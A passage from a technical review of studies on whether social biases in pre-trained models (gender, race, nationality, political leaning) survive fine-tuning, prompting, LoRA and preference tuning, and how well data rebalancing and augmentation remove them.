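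Overall balanced accuracy hardly changed. On one hate-speech dataset, it was 88.7% for the original model and between 88.3% and 88.8% for the others. The differences were larger for hate speech against particular groups:

| Target of the hate speech | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
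| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

Both left-leaning models were better than both right-leaning ones at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, and slightly worse at detecting it against white people. Feng and colleagues also say that right-leaning models are better at detecting hate speech against men, but the right-leaning Reddit model scored lowest of all for men.

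Most of these differences are only one or two points. The overall scores varied by up to 0.7 points between runs, and scores for individual groups probably varied more. Still, this is the clearest evidence here that changing only the pre-training text can change how a text classifier treats different groups. The cause may not be political opinion itself, because left-leaning and right-leaning sites also differ in how often they discuss each group.

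### Photographs with a planted bias

Researchers can plant a bias in pre-training much more precisely with images. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained a network on the modified collection. They then fine-tuned the network on other tasks whose training pictures had no yellow squares. To measure the remaining bias, they added the square to test pictures that the network had classified correctly and counted how often the answer became wrong.

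Across a range of tasks, the square caused more errors in a network pre-trained on pictures with the square than in one pre-trained on clean pictures. The effect was weaker after fine-tuning the whole network than after training only its last layer. With whole-network fine-tuning, the square affected other network designs less than it affected ResNet-18, the design in the main experiments. Putting the square on more of the pre-training pictures made the original network more sensitive to it, but made no clear difference after fine-tuning.

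The researchers next scattered yellow squares over the new training pictures regardless of their class. Fine-tuning the whole network then removed the bias, while training only the last layer did not.

They also planted two biases that were more natural. In the first, a network learned to tell dogs from cats using pictures in which people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 485 new pictures of each animal, all without people. Even after they fine-tuned the whole network, it was more likely to answer "dog" if a person was in the picture.

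The other bias linked gender with age. The network learned to recognise young and old faces from 10,000 photographs of celebrities, in which women made up 80% of the young faces and men 80% of the old ones. Fine-tuning then used 10,000 other photographs, again half young and half old, in one of three mixes:

| Fine-tuning photographs | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
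| Women only | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Mostly women | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Equal numbers | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Gender was unrelated to age in all three mixes, but every fine-tuned network was more sensitive to gender than one that had started from balanced photographs.

Salman and colleagues found the same kind of transfer in ordinary ImageNet networks, without deliberately adding a bias. These networks associate a chain-like pattern with the class "chain-link fence". CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training pictures and no such class. Yet after a network was fine-tuned on it, laying the pattern over test pictures pushed the network's answers towards one particular class. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 was unaffected, so the sensitivity must have come from pre-training.

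### Nationalities in news summaries

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, studied models that summarise texts. They took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies and replaced each person's name with one from another country. For example, they changed the French sprinter Antoine Richard's name to Naoki Tsukahara, but the text still described a French athlete. One model's summary gave Tsukahara's birthplace as Tokyo.

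The researchers counted how often a summary gave the nationality suggested by the new name instead of the nationality stated in the text. They compared two base models, BART and PEGASUS, fine-tuned on the same news summaries.

| Origin of the new name | BART | PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|
| America | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Europe | 13.1% | 1.4% |
| Asia | 27.1% | 4.6% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 1.6% |

They then asked each model, before any fine-tuning, to complete "[Name] is a citizen of". BART chose the expected country for 71% of Asian names and 14% of American ones. Across nationalities, the base model's success on this test correlated strongly with the error rate in summaries (about 0.8 for both models).

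PEGASUS made fewer errors partly because it copied longer passages from the article, about 8.5 words or word pieces at a time compared with 2 for BART. A model that copies "a former athlete from France" doesn't have to supply a nationality itself. Fine-tuning BART on two other collections of news summaries also reduced the errors, but the correlation with the base model remained, at 0.91 and 0.94. Training only a small set of new weights added to BART cut its overall error rate from 12.9% to 6.7%, but the same nationalities again had the most errors.

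Here, the task data influenced how often the bias appeared, and the base model apparently determined whom it affected. Ladhak and colleagues didn't change the base model's associations directly, so their evidence for the base model's role is correlational. Some names may also be more closely tied to one country than others are. For example, Vietnamese is mainly the language of Vietnam, whereas people speak Swahili in several countries.

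### Chatbots and general instructions

Studies of chatbots mostly find that pre-training has a lasting influence. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* swapped instruction data between two base models, then grouped the resulting models in different ways and scored each grouping on a scale from −1 to 1. A higher score means that models' cognitive biases were more similar within groups than between them. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups.

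However, even 0.104 indicates loose groups. The two base models, OLMo and T5, also differ in design and size, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training text.

The same pattern appears in the models' internal signals. Yahia and colleagues copied these signals from base models into their chatbot versions, and vice versa. The copied signals had about the same effect on stereotyped preferences as signals from the same model, which suggests that later training kept the underlying representations. *How far can bias go?* (2024) reports that instruction training made OLMo's answers represent women and men more evenly in various occupations, but stereotyped associations persisted.

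Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, checked whether instruction data could explain gender differences in the stories OLMo 3 writes about workers. The data contained 7.7% more female words than male ones, which they consider too small a difference to explain the effects. But a word count is only a rough guide. Steed and colleagues' rebalancing experiment shows that texts can still describe women and men very differently when the numbers are equal.

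### Why the studies disagree

The contents of the task data explain more of the disagreement than anything else. Changing the base model made little difference when comments about a group linked it with toxicity, but pre-training made a large difference once the researchers deleted those comments. Similarly, the yellow square kept its effect when the new pictures contained no squares, and lost it when squares appeared at random and the whole network could learn. The linear account predicts this, since training changes the weight on a cue only if the cue appears in the data.

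The face experiment fits the linear account less well, because the bias survived even when the new photographs showed equal numbers of young and old people of each gender. But under that account an old association can fade slowly, and the training lasted only about 200 updates (20 passes through 10,000 photographs in batches of 1,024). Longer training might have removed the bias.

The film reviews seem to be another exception. They contain many gender words, yet the choice of base model still affected the classifier's bias more than deleting those words did. This may be because gender words barely help predict a film's rating, whereas they help predict occupation because some occupations are mostly female and others mostly male. If a cue barely helps predict the labels in the task data, most of the remaining bias will come from the base model, but it will usually be small. The gaps in the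 film-review study were under 2% of the scale. Counting how often each gender word appears in positive and negative reviews would test this explanation.

The amount of task data probably matters too, although the evidence is mixed. Bias from pre-training persisted after fine-tuning on 970 pictures of cats and dogs, but had little effect in the task with 400,000 biographies. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the choice of political text changed balanced accuracy by 2.6 points on a misinformation task with about 21,000 training examples. On the two hate-speech datasets, with about 77,000 and 133,000 examples, it changed accuracy by 0.4 and 0.9 points. But detecting misinformation is also a more political task, and the effect was larger on the larger hate-speech dataset. In the cross-lingual sentiment study, the base model often mattered most even with 200,000 reviews. None of these comparisons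 varies only the amount of data.

The studies also differed in how much they changed the base model. The base models in the sentiment studies differed in design, size or language, as well as in stereotypes. Steed and colleagues' much narrower debiasing reduced only the association between pronouns and occupations. The biographies contained no pronouns, so the classifier relied on other words, whose associations may have survived the debiasing. The result is therefore strong evidence against that debiasing method, but weaker evidence that pre-training doesn't matter. A more thorough test, removing pre-training altogether, still left the occupational bias almost unchanged.

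Some of the strongest evidence for transfer is only correlational. Sivakumar and colleagues report correlations of at least 0.94 between gender bias in base models and in the same models after prompting. Steed and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 for occupations, but it turned out to reflect the task data. Prompted models have no task data in this sense, so it can't explain their correlations. Task data could still explain the results for summaries, because Ladhak and colleagues didn't control for how often names and nationalities occurred together in the news articles, and all three collections of summaries might contain similar associations. The experiments with yellow squares and political text avoid this problem because the researchers changed the pre-training data themselves.

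Finally, the studies measure different things. The sentiment tests measure only how the classifier responds to the swapped word, which depends heavily on how the base model represents that word. The occupation test compares biographies of different people, so its results also reflect every other difference between women's and men's biographies, and the classifier learns from the task data which of those differences to use. Even in the same classifier, a swap test is therefore more likely to show the influence of pre-training, while a comparison of error rates is more likely to show the influence of fine-tuning.

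The form of the output also matters. A summariser can write "Japan" because its base model associates a name with that country, whereas an occupation classifier can only choose from 28 labels learned during fine-tuning. An association in the base model affects the classifier's output only if it makes one of those labels more likely.

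## Does the method of adaptation change the outcome?

The method of adaptation affects the strength of a bias and sometimes its direction. Prompting leaves a model favouring the same groups as before, though often by less. Low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, gives much the same results as full fine-tuning when both have learned the task equally well. Preference tuning can turn a slight preference in its data into one the model shows almost every time. Few of the studies behind these findings involved sentiment classification, so they are only indirect evidence about it.

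### Prompting

Sivakumar and colleagues measured how much of a model's gender bias remains when the model answers a prompt. They also tried step-by-step prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

The task was to work out who a pronoun refers to. The researchers used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and contain a "he" or "she". Half of the sentences have only one reading that makes sense, and the other half are ambiguous, as in "The mechanic phoned the secretary because she was worried" (an invented example). The prompted model chose one of the two occupations or "Unknown".

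For each of 40 occupations, the researchers compared how often the model chose it in sentences with male and with female pronouns. If a model picks "mechanic" in 70% of the sentences with "he" and 30% of those with "she", the bias for mechanics is 40 percentage points. They measured the biases once with the model simply continuing a text and again with a prompt, then correlated the two sets of results. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, the only model they tested with step-by-step prompting. The bias columns show the average size of the bias in percentage points.

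| | Clear sentences | Ambiguous sentences | All sentences | Correlation with the unprompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 27.7 | 46.0 | 36.9 | |
| Direct question | 7.3 | 48.7 | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| Question after three worked examples | 5.6 | 45.9 | 25.7 | 0.97 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 | 53.3 | 34.4 | 0.98 |

The correlations show that the same occupations leaned the same way with and without a prompt, but not how much bias remained. Asking the model a direct question removed almost three quarters of the bias on clear sentences but none on ambiguous ones, even though the model could have answered "Unknown".

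The paper's text describes step-by-step prompting as the fairest method for this model, but its figures show that this method produced more bias than a direct question. This comparison may be unreliable, because the direct-question figures are identical to those for Mistral 7B and one of the two rows is probably a copying mistake.

The "unprompted" models had already been trained to follow instructions, so Sivakumar and colleagues checked the effect of that training separately. It lowered the average bias from 40.9 to 34.1 points in Mistral 7B and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon 40B. The correlation between the versions before and after instruction training was 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon.

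### Can a better prompt remove the bias?

Telling a model to be fair has little effect on its bias. In *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), asking Llama 3 8B for answers that promote gender equality lowered its average bias from 27.8 to 25.8 points, while asking for answers that embrace misogyny raised it to 32.8. Across four models, the bias measured with either kind of instruction had a correlation of 0.92 or higher with the bias measured without one.

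Worked examples can reduce bias more. Sivakumar and colleagues lowered the same model's average bias to 15.1 points by giving it 100 examples that contradicted the stereotypes, with extra examples for the occupations where it was most biased.

A blunter approach was to begin the prompt with statements about the occupations in the sentence, such as "all flutists are men, and all drummers are women". The correlation then became negative (−0.62), so the model tended to lean the opposite way from before. Its accuracy on clear sentences that fit the stereotype fell from 98% to 80%. Replacing "all" with "most" worked better, with an average bias of 9.3 points and 95% accuracy on those sentences.

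The most effective prompt for Llama 3 8B had the model reason about a version of the text with neutral placeholders before it saw the original terms.

| Model | Average bias, direct question | Average bias, placeholders first | Correlation with the unprompted model, placeholders first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.8 | 5.7 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.9 | 6.0 | 0.88 |
| Falcon 40B | 28.2 | 18.0 | 0.93 |
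| Mistral 7B | 27.8 | 16.4 | 0.95 |

Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that no prompt consistently stops bias from transferring, since the correlation stayed high in three of the four models. But the bias shrank by at least a third in all four, and a job applicant would care about the size of the bias, not whether what remains follows the old pattern. As the bias shrank in Falcon 40B, its accuracy also dropped, from 93% to 77%.

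The researchers also tested other kinds of bias with questions about short scenarios. The correlations were 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. The age correlation is less impressive than it looks because they calculated it from only two groups, old and not old, over five runs. With two groups, any steady difference in the same direction gives a correlation close to 1.

None of these prompts asked for a sentiment label. If the pattern carries over to sentiment classification, prompted models should show little bias on clearly positive or negative reviews and more on lukewarm ones, but this is a guess based on a different task.

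### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the base model's weights and trains a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's grids of weights, with d rows and k columns, the adapted grid is

W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, but at rank 8 the two added matrices have only 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many. This saves a great deal of memory, so many developers use LoRA for large models.

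LoRA can change the model less than full fine-tuning can, so it might leave more of the base model's bias in place but pick up less bias from the task data. Which method is fairer could therefore depend on whether the base model or the task data is more biased.

Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, found that LoRA preserved bias from the base model. They collected toxic or stereotyped sentences that Llama-2 7B and OPT 1.3B had written about gender and sexual orientation, had another model write harmless alternatives, and trained the original models on the alternatives. Full fine-tuning removed most of the harmful output. LoRA at low ranks left most of it in place, and higher ranks came closer to full fine-tuning. The low-rank versions' word probabilities also stayed closest to the base model's.

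These results may partly reflect unfinished training, which leaves more of the base model's associations in place. Training covered the data only once, and the single reported learning rate may have suited full fine-tuning better. Most experiments were run only once, and the model that wrote the harmless alternatives also judged the results.

Their paper also covers sentiment classification. In one data mix, GPT-2's accuracy on film reviews differed between two groups of reviews by 7.8 points at LoRA rank 2 and by 2.0 points after full fine-tuning. For OPT 1.3B, the gap was 7.2 points at rank 2 and 5.9 after full fine-tuning, and on a second sentiment dataset the rank made almost no difference. The paper doesn't identify the groups as demographic, and they may be positive and negative reviews, so the results don't establish that LoRA makes sentiment classifiers less fair to women or men.

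### When both methods have learned the task

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning more carefully in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*. They checked that LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning at each task, raising the rank where necessary, and repeated the classification experiments with five random seeds. For hate speech about different religions, races, genders and sexualities, neither method was consistently less fair. Some measures favoured full fine-tuning with one base model and LoRA with another.

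They also fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B to translate from Turkish, whose pronouns don't indicate gender, into English. When the training translations used "he" and "she" equally often for each kind of sentence, both methods produced balanced translations. When all the training translations followed stereotypes, both produced strongly stereotyped ones. The task data mattered far more here than the choice of method. Mistral was about equally biased with either method, while Llama-2 was less biased with LoRA.

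The rank made little difference to fairness once it was high enough for good translations. That supports the idea that the low-rank models in Das, Romanelli and colleagues' experiments had learned too little.

In an experiment closer to author bias, Ding and colleagues trained the two models on 50,000 three-star Yelp reviews that gave no clear indication of the writer's gender. They then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the writer being a man or a woman. Training on these reviews tended to bring the two probabilities closer together, and LoRA left no more bias than full fine-tuning did. This suggests that gender-neutral task data can weaken an association from pre-training, although the researchers tested the models on the same reviews used for training.

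The form of the question could have completely changed the result. On yes-or-no questions, the fully fine-tuned Llama-2 answered "Yes" for more than 99% of the reviews, and the LoRA version answered "No" for 99%. Swapping the meaning of the two answers didn't change this, so the models were biased towards a word rather than a gender.

### Speeches in the European Parliament

A later study appears to show LoRA making gender bias worse. In *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025) asked models to guess politicians' gender from their speeches, then used LoRA to train two of the models on 5,000 labelled speeches. The table includes the F1 score for each gender, which combines the share of that gender's speeches the model identifies correctly with the share of its guesses of that gender that are right.

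| Model | Accuracy | F1 for women | F1 for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompted | 60.0 | 37.2 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after LoRA | 60.7 | 19.9 | 74.9 |
| Mistral Large, prompted | 63.6 | 44.9 | 72.8 |
| Mistral Large, after LoRA | 61.8 | 32.1 | 75.3 |

Before training, Llama correctly identified about 29% of the women's speeches as given by women. Its scores imply that this fell to roughly 12% after training. Men gave 59% of the test speeches, so a program that always answered "male" would have been right almost as often as the trained Llama.

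Yang, Han and Baldwin didn't fine-tune either model in full, so the drop may be unrelated to LoRA. Men gave about 55% of the speeches in the full training set. If formal speeches reveal little about gender, guessing the more common answer is a simple way to reduce the loss. Full fine-tuning could easily produce the same bias amplification.

The experiment with news summaries showed that smaller changes don't always preserve more bias. The evidence gives little reason to expect LoRA to be less fair than full fine-tuning, as long as it learns the task properly.

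### Preference tuning

Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, where an annotator has chosen the better one. Developers use it mainly to make chatbots more helpful. A common version is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. For a chosen answer a and a rejected answer b, the loss is

L = −log σ(β [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))])

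Here π is the probability the model in training assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training, and σ converts a score into a probability. The constant β controls how close the model stays to its starting point.

The formula can amplify a bias in the choices. Suppose two answers are identical except for the name at the end, and annotators pick the one signed with a woman's name 73% of the time, a preference of about 1 in log-odds. The loss is lowest when β times the bracketed term also equals 1, which multiplies the odds of the woman's name by e^(1/β). With a β of 0.25, the odds rise about 55-fold. A model that first used women's names half the time would end up using them 98% of the time.

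In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) tested this by planting a bias in the preference data. They took existing questions with pairs of answers and signed each answer with a first name that suggested both a gender and a race. Each pair then received four votes from a pool of 60 simulated annotators. The votes depended partly on the quality of the answer and partly on the name, with an average preference of about 1 on the log-odds scale for women's names and for names associated with Black people. Both models used each type of name about equally often at the start, so any later skew had to come from the preference data.

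| Model and method | Women's names before | Women's names after | Black-associated names before | Black-associated names after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, full fine-tuning | 49.8% | 96.4% | 51.7% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 46.5% | 96.7% | 52.1% | 98.6% |

The figures are the probabilities that the models gave to each type of name, averaged over three training runs. A third of the annotators leaned towards white-associated names, but preference tuning amplified the majority's preference so much that the trained models almost never used those names.

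Full fine-tuning and LoRA gave almost the same result, but the comparison isn't controlled because the two models differ in size and design. The result does show that a model can learn a strong new bias through LoRA, which is consistent with the experiment with stereotyped translations.

The amplification was weaker with real people. Ferrara and colleagues used the choices of 227 annotators, who tended to prefer longer answers and, about as strongly, answers with formatting such as headings. DPO made the small model's answers 33% longer and the larger model's 22% longer, but the share of formatted answers hardly rose. The strength of a preference in the data therefore doesn't determine how much the model's behaviour will change. A name at the end of an answer may be unusually easy to change, since the rest of the text can stay the same.

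The researchers' method adds an adjustable number for the annotators' preference, so that training doesn't have to treat that preference as a sign of quality. This undid 81% to 95% of the shift in the signatures, but a developer has to specify which feature to correct for. The votes also can't show whether annotators are biased towards a feature or right to value it, so someone has to judge that, as they do when calling a feature "spurious".

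### More text without labels

Developers sometimes continue pre-training on unlabelled text from a particular group or field before fine-tuning the model for a task. The political experiment with hate speech used this approach and found small differences in the finished classifiers. Two other studies measured how such text affects the model's associations.

Garimella, Amarnath and Mihalcea (2022), in *Demographic-Aware Language Model Fine-tuning as a Bias Mitigation Technique*, trained BERT further on either 50,000 texts by women or 50,000 by men. They then measured how much more strongly BERT associated men with careers and women with family than the reverse, using a version of the Word Embedding Association Test that places the words in short sentences. A score of zero means no difference. Each score is the average of two tests, one with names and one with words such as "man" and "woman",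 ignoring the direction of the bias.

| Further training | Blogs | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Text by women | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Text by men | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Training on women's text barely changed the average association, and raised it slightly with the Reddit comments, although the researchers present it as a way to reduce bias. Men's text had a larger effect, increasing the association by more than 70%. Smaller samples of women's text gave averages from 0.20 to 0.31, with no steady trend. The women's blogs sometimes reversed the association for words such as "man" and "woman", so that BERT linked women slightly more with careers.

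The results for race contradict each other. Garimella and colleagues measured how much more strongly BERT associated European American names and terms with pleasant words than African American ones. The original model scored 0.23. After further training on web pages, it scored 0.14 with text from Africa and 0.31 with text from North America. With Reddit comments, the order reversed, with scores of 0.36 for Africa and 0.17 for North America. Text from Africa is also a poor substitute for text by African Americans, so neither result provides much evidence about their writing.

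In *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, Wald and Pfahler (2023) used much more text, training GPT-Neo 1.3B on posts and replies from six online communities, with 1.5 to 2.8 million examples from each. They then asked each model questions such as "What do you think about [group]?" and scored the sentiment of 13,300 answers on a scale from −1 to 1. The table shows two of the gaps calculated from their average scores.

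| Community | Rich minus poor | Christian minus Muslim |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Cryptocurrency forums | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| WallStreetBets (share trading) | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| COVID-19 discussions | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| NoNewNormal (opposed to COVID-19 measures) | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Ummah (a Muslim forum) | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ChristianChat (a Christian forum) | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Every community's text narrowed the gap in how positive the models were towards rich and poor people. The gap between Christians and Muslims shrank in four models, stayed about the same in one and nearly doubled in ChristianChat. That model was about as positive towards Christians as the original model but much less positive towards Muslims.

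Wald and Pfahler argue that differences between the trained models must come from the communities' text, because everything else was the same. That is reasonable for the large differences, although they trained each model only once. The argument doesn't apply to a bias that every model shares, such as the preference for rich people, which could come from the original model.

That preference could also come from the test. The program that scored the replies treats "poor" as a negative word and "rich" as a positive one, and replies often repeat words from the question. If the trained models repeated those words less often than the original did, the gap would narrow without any change in bias. The gap between Christians and Muslims is better evidence, because it widened for one community and narrowed for others under the same scoring.

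The two studies show that a moderate amount of unlabelled text can shift a model's associations in either direction. Neither went on to train a classifier, so they don't show how much that shift would affect sentiment scores.

### Machine-generated training text

Developers increasingly fine-tune models on text written by other models. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that such text can strengthen a model's social biases even when each example looks harmless. They saw this in three families of open models. Developers therefore still need to test the finished model, even if they have checked the training examples for offensive or stereotyped content.

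## Can changing the fine-tuning data or the training remove the bias?

Changing the fine-tuning data or the training often makes a classifier less biased, but no remedy that researchers have tried removes bias reliably. For author bias, the best-supported remedy is to balance the groups within each label. Researchers have tested most of the other remedies on photographs, stereotyped sentences or hate speech, so it is unclear how well they would work on reviews.

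### Choosing different training examples

The most encouraging results come from networks that classify photographs. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) pre-trained a network to tell women from men in pictures of celebrities, then fine-tuned it to recognise 11 other attributes, using 1,024 pictures for each. They fine-tuned three other networks in the same way, which had been pre-trained on other tasks, such as spotting hats. They measured bias as the false positive rate for women minus the rate for men.

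The network pre-trained on gender was no more biased than the others for seven of the attributes, but it was more biased for the remaining four, which included earrings and eye bags. Pre-training bias mattered most when an attribute was strongly correlated with gender and hard to recognise. It also faded with more data, after about 512 pictures for earrings and 4,096 for eye bags.

Wang and Russakovsky then tried to correct the bias by changing only the fine-tuning data. At first, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags in both the fine-tuning and the test pictures. The researchers raised that share in the fine-tuning pictures, either by choosing different pictures or by giving some of the existing ones more weight. The table shows the results for MoCo, a network pre-trained on unlabelled photographs. AUC is the chance that the network gives a random picture with eye bags a higher score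 than a random picture without them.

| Women's share of training pictures with eye bags | Different pictures: AUC | Different pictures: gap | Reweighting: AUC | Reweighting: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.89 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.89 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

At a 20% share, the network wrongly labeled men as having eye bags far more often than women. Choosing pictures to raise the share to 30% cut the gap by two fifths without lowering AUC, and raising it to 40% almost closed the gap but lowered AUC by 0.03. Reweighting helped less, perhaps because it repeats pictures of the same few women with eye bags instead of adding new ones. With only 128 training pictures, reducing the gap required larger changes.

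A small change to the fine-tuning data also helped when some versions of an object were rare in the pre-training data. A network pre-trained mostly on photographs from richer countries was fine-tuned on 128 pictures to recognise everyday objects from around the world. When 10% of those pictures came from a geographically diverse collection, the right object was among the network's top five guesses 8.4% of the time. At 20%, this rose to 21.7%. A network pre-trained on more diverse photographs reached 13.1% with the 10% mix, so in this case improving the fine-tuning data helped more than improving the pre-training data.

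All these experiments used the same network design and retrained every layer. They also studied cues that the researchers could identify and count, which is harder to do in text.

### Balancing dialects and genders in text

Steed and colleagues' rebalancing of biographies barely changed their classifier's pattern of bias, but a similar method has worked elsewhere. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, balanced the groups within each label. One way to do this is to give every text a weight:

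weight = texts with this label ÷ (number of groups × texts with this label from this group)

In the training data Han and colleagues used, 40% of the tweets were positive and in African American English (AAE), and 10% were positive and in standard English. Each positive AAE tweet therefore gets a weight of 50 / (2 × 40) = 0.625, and each positive standard English tweet gets 50 / (2 × 10) = 2.5, so the two dialects count equally in the loss on positive tweets. Discarding texts from the larger group can have the same effect, and Han and colleagues got their main results this way.

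Balancing reduced the true positive rate gap between dialects from 31.0 to 21.5 points and raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.0%. Accuracy probably rose because the test tweets were balanced, so relying on dialect no longer helped. The remaining gap is close to the 19 points that Ravfogel and colleagues found with balanced tweets.

For biographies, balancing women and men within each occupation reduced the gap between them from 16.0 to 9.7 points, but accuracy also fell, from 82.3% to 79.4%. Balancing had shrunk the training set from 257,000 biographies to 37,000. Giving women and men equal weight overall, but not within each occupation, left the gap at 15.6 points.

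This doesn't necessarily contradict Steed and colleagues. They reported that the same occupations remained the most biased, which can be true even if every gap shrinks. Also, Han and colleagues trained only new layers on top of fixed BERT features, whereas Steed and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model.

### Balancing thousands of words at once

A review contains many cues, and balancing some of them can unbalance others. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried to balance thousands of words at once. They used tasks in which no single word should determine the answer, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing or whether one sentence implies another.

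In one of their datasets, the word "nobody" appears in 2,368 training examples labelled "contradiction" and in only 13 with the other two labels combined. The researchers used a program to search for example weights that would make every common word equally associated with every label. To balance "nobody" alone, each of the 13 exceptions would have to count about 364 times as much as an ordinary example (2 × 2,368 / 13). A model could memorise those 13 sentences without learning anything general about the word.

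The weights reduced the average imbalance by about 30% in one dataset and 70% in two others, but increased it in a fourth. Serrano and colleagues left out the fourth dataset and fine-tuned RoBERTa on the three improved ones, with three random seeds each. They then checked whether the models were more accurate on test examples whose labels matched the usual label for their words.

Reweighting left a significant difference in two datasets, with p-values of at most 0.000012. These p-values make it almost certain that some bias remained, but they don't measure how large it was. In the third dataset, where the evidence of bias was already weak, reweighting left no significant difference. Overall accuracy changed by only about a point.

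Models trained from scratch on the reweighted data were also biased, so pre-training can't be the whole explanation. Part of the reason may be that balancing single words made pairs of words less balanced. In the dataset with "nobody", the average imbalance of word pairs rose from 0.059 to 0.122. Similarly, a developer could balance "husband" across positive and negative reviews and still leave "my husband" mostly positive.

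Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to reduce bias, but none of their tests concerned demographic groups. Their conclusion is plausible when bias comes from thousands of overlapping cues, but less plausible when it comes from one known cue, such as the dialect in Han and colleagues' tweets.

### Adding gender-swapped copies

Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of each text with the gender words swapped and the label unchanged. If "she saves the film" is labeled positive, the training data also include "he saves the film" with a positive label. The choice between "he" and "she" then no longer helps predict the label. Jentzsch and Turan balanced their film reviews this way. This removed much of the classifiers' consistent preference for one gender but left them about as sensitive to individual swaps as before.

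The method targets subject bias and does almost nothing about author bias, because both copies keep the writer's style. Some copies also make little sense, such as "he gave birth to twins". Training on many such sentences can make a model worse at ordinary language.

Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, tried to fix that problem with a method called Context-CDA. A program first swaps the gender words, and a larger language model then rewrites each copy with more context. The researchers use the smaller model, which is the one they want to debias, to help identify copies whose meaning is uncertain to that model. They discard the 30% with the greatest uncertainty and train the smaller model on the rest.

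They tested how often each model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite (50% means no preference) and how often it preferred a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one.

| Further training | BERT: stereotyped | BERT: meaningful | GPT-2: stereotyped | GPT-2: meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 79.9% | 63.2% | 77.5% |
| Plain swapping | 58.6% | 68.4% | 57.3% | 69.6% |
| Context-CDA | 57.8% | 78.7% | 56.1% | 75.3% |

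Context-CDA avoided most of the damage that plain swapping did to the models' language ability. It reduced the preference for stereotypes only slightly more than plain swapping did, and most of the preference in BERT remained.

Context-CDA's advantage over plain swapping mostly disappeared after fine-tuning for particular tasks. Context-CDA did no better on gender gaps in occupation classification or in judging whether one sentence implies another, and it reduced bias more than plain swapping only for BERT on sentence similarity. Parihar and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to classify the sentiment of film reviews, but measured only accuracy, which was equal to or slightly higher than with plain swapping.

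The swapped texts came from news commentary rather than labelled task data. Using Context-CDA on reviews would carry another risk, because the added context could make a review sound more or less favourable without changing its label.

### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a large group counts for more than a small one. Worst-group training, a form of distributionally robust optimisation, instead minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

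minimise over all weights θ: the largest of L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …

where each L is the average loss for one group.

Suppose group A wrote 90% of the reviews and group B wrote 10%. One classifier has a loss of 0.20 for A and 0.60 for B, which averages 0.24. Another has losses of 0.30 and 0.35, which average about 0.31. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so it would produce the first classifier. Worst-group training would produce the second because its highest group loss is 0.35 rather than 0.60, but the loss for group A would be 0.30 instead of 0.20.

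Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) adapted this idea to language models in *Robust Debias*. Their method, RobustDebias, uses a small additional network to sort training sentences into groups and gives more weight to rarer kinds of bias. It then trains the language model on the sentences with the largest losses in each group. The model was trained to fill in a hidden word in template sentences about people.

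The stereotype test is of the same kind as before, with 50% meaning no preference. Here the training sentences covered gender, race and religion.

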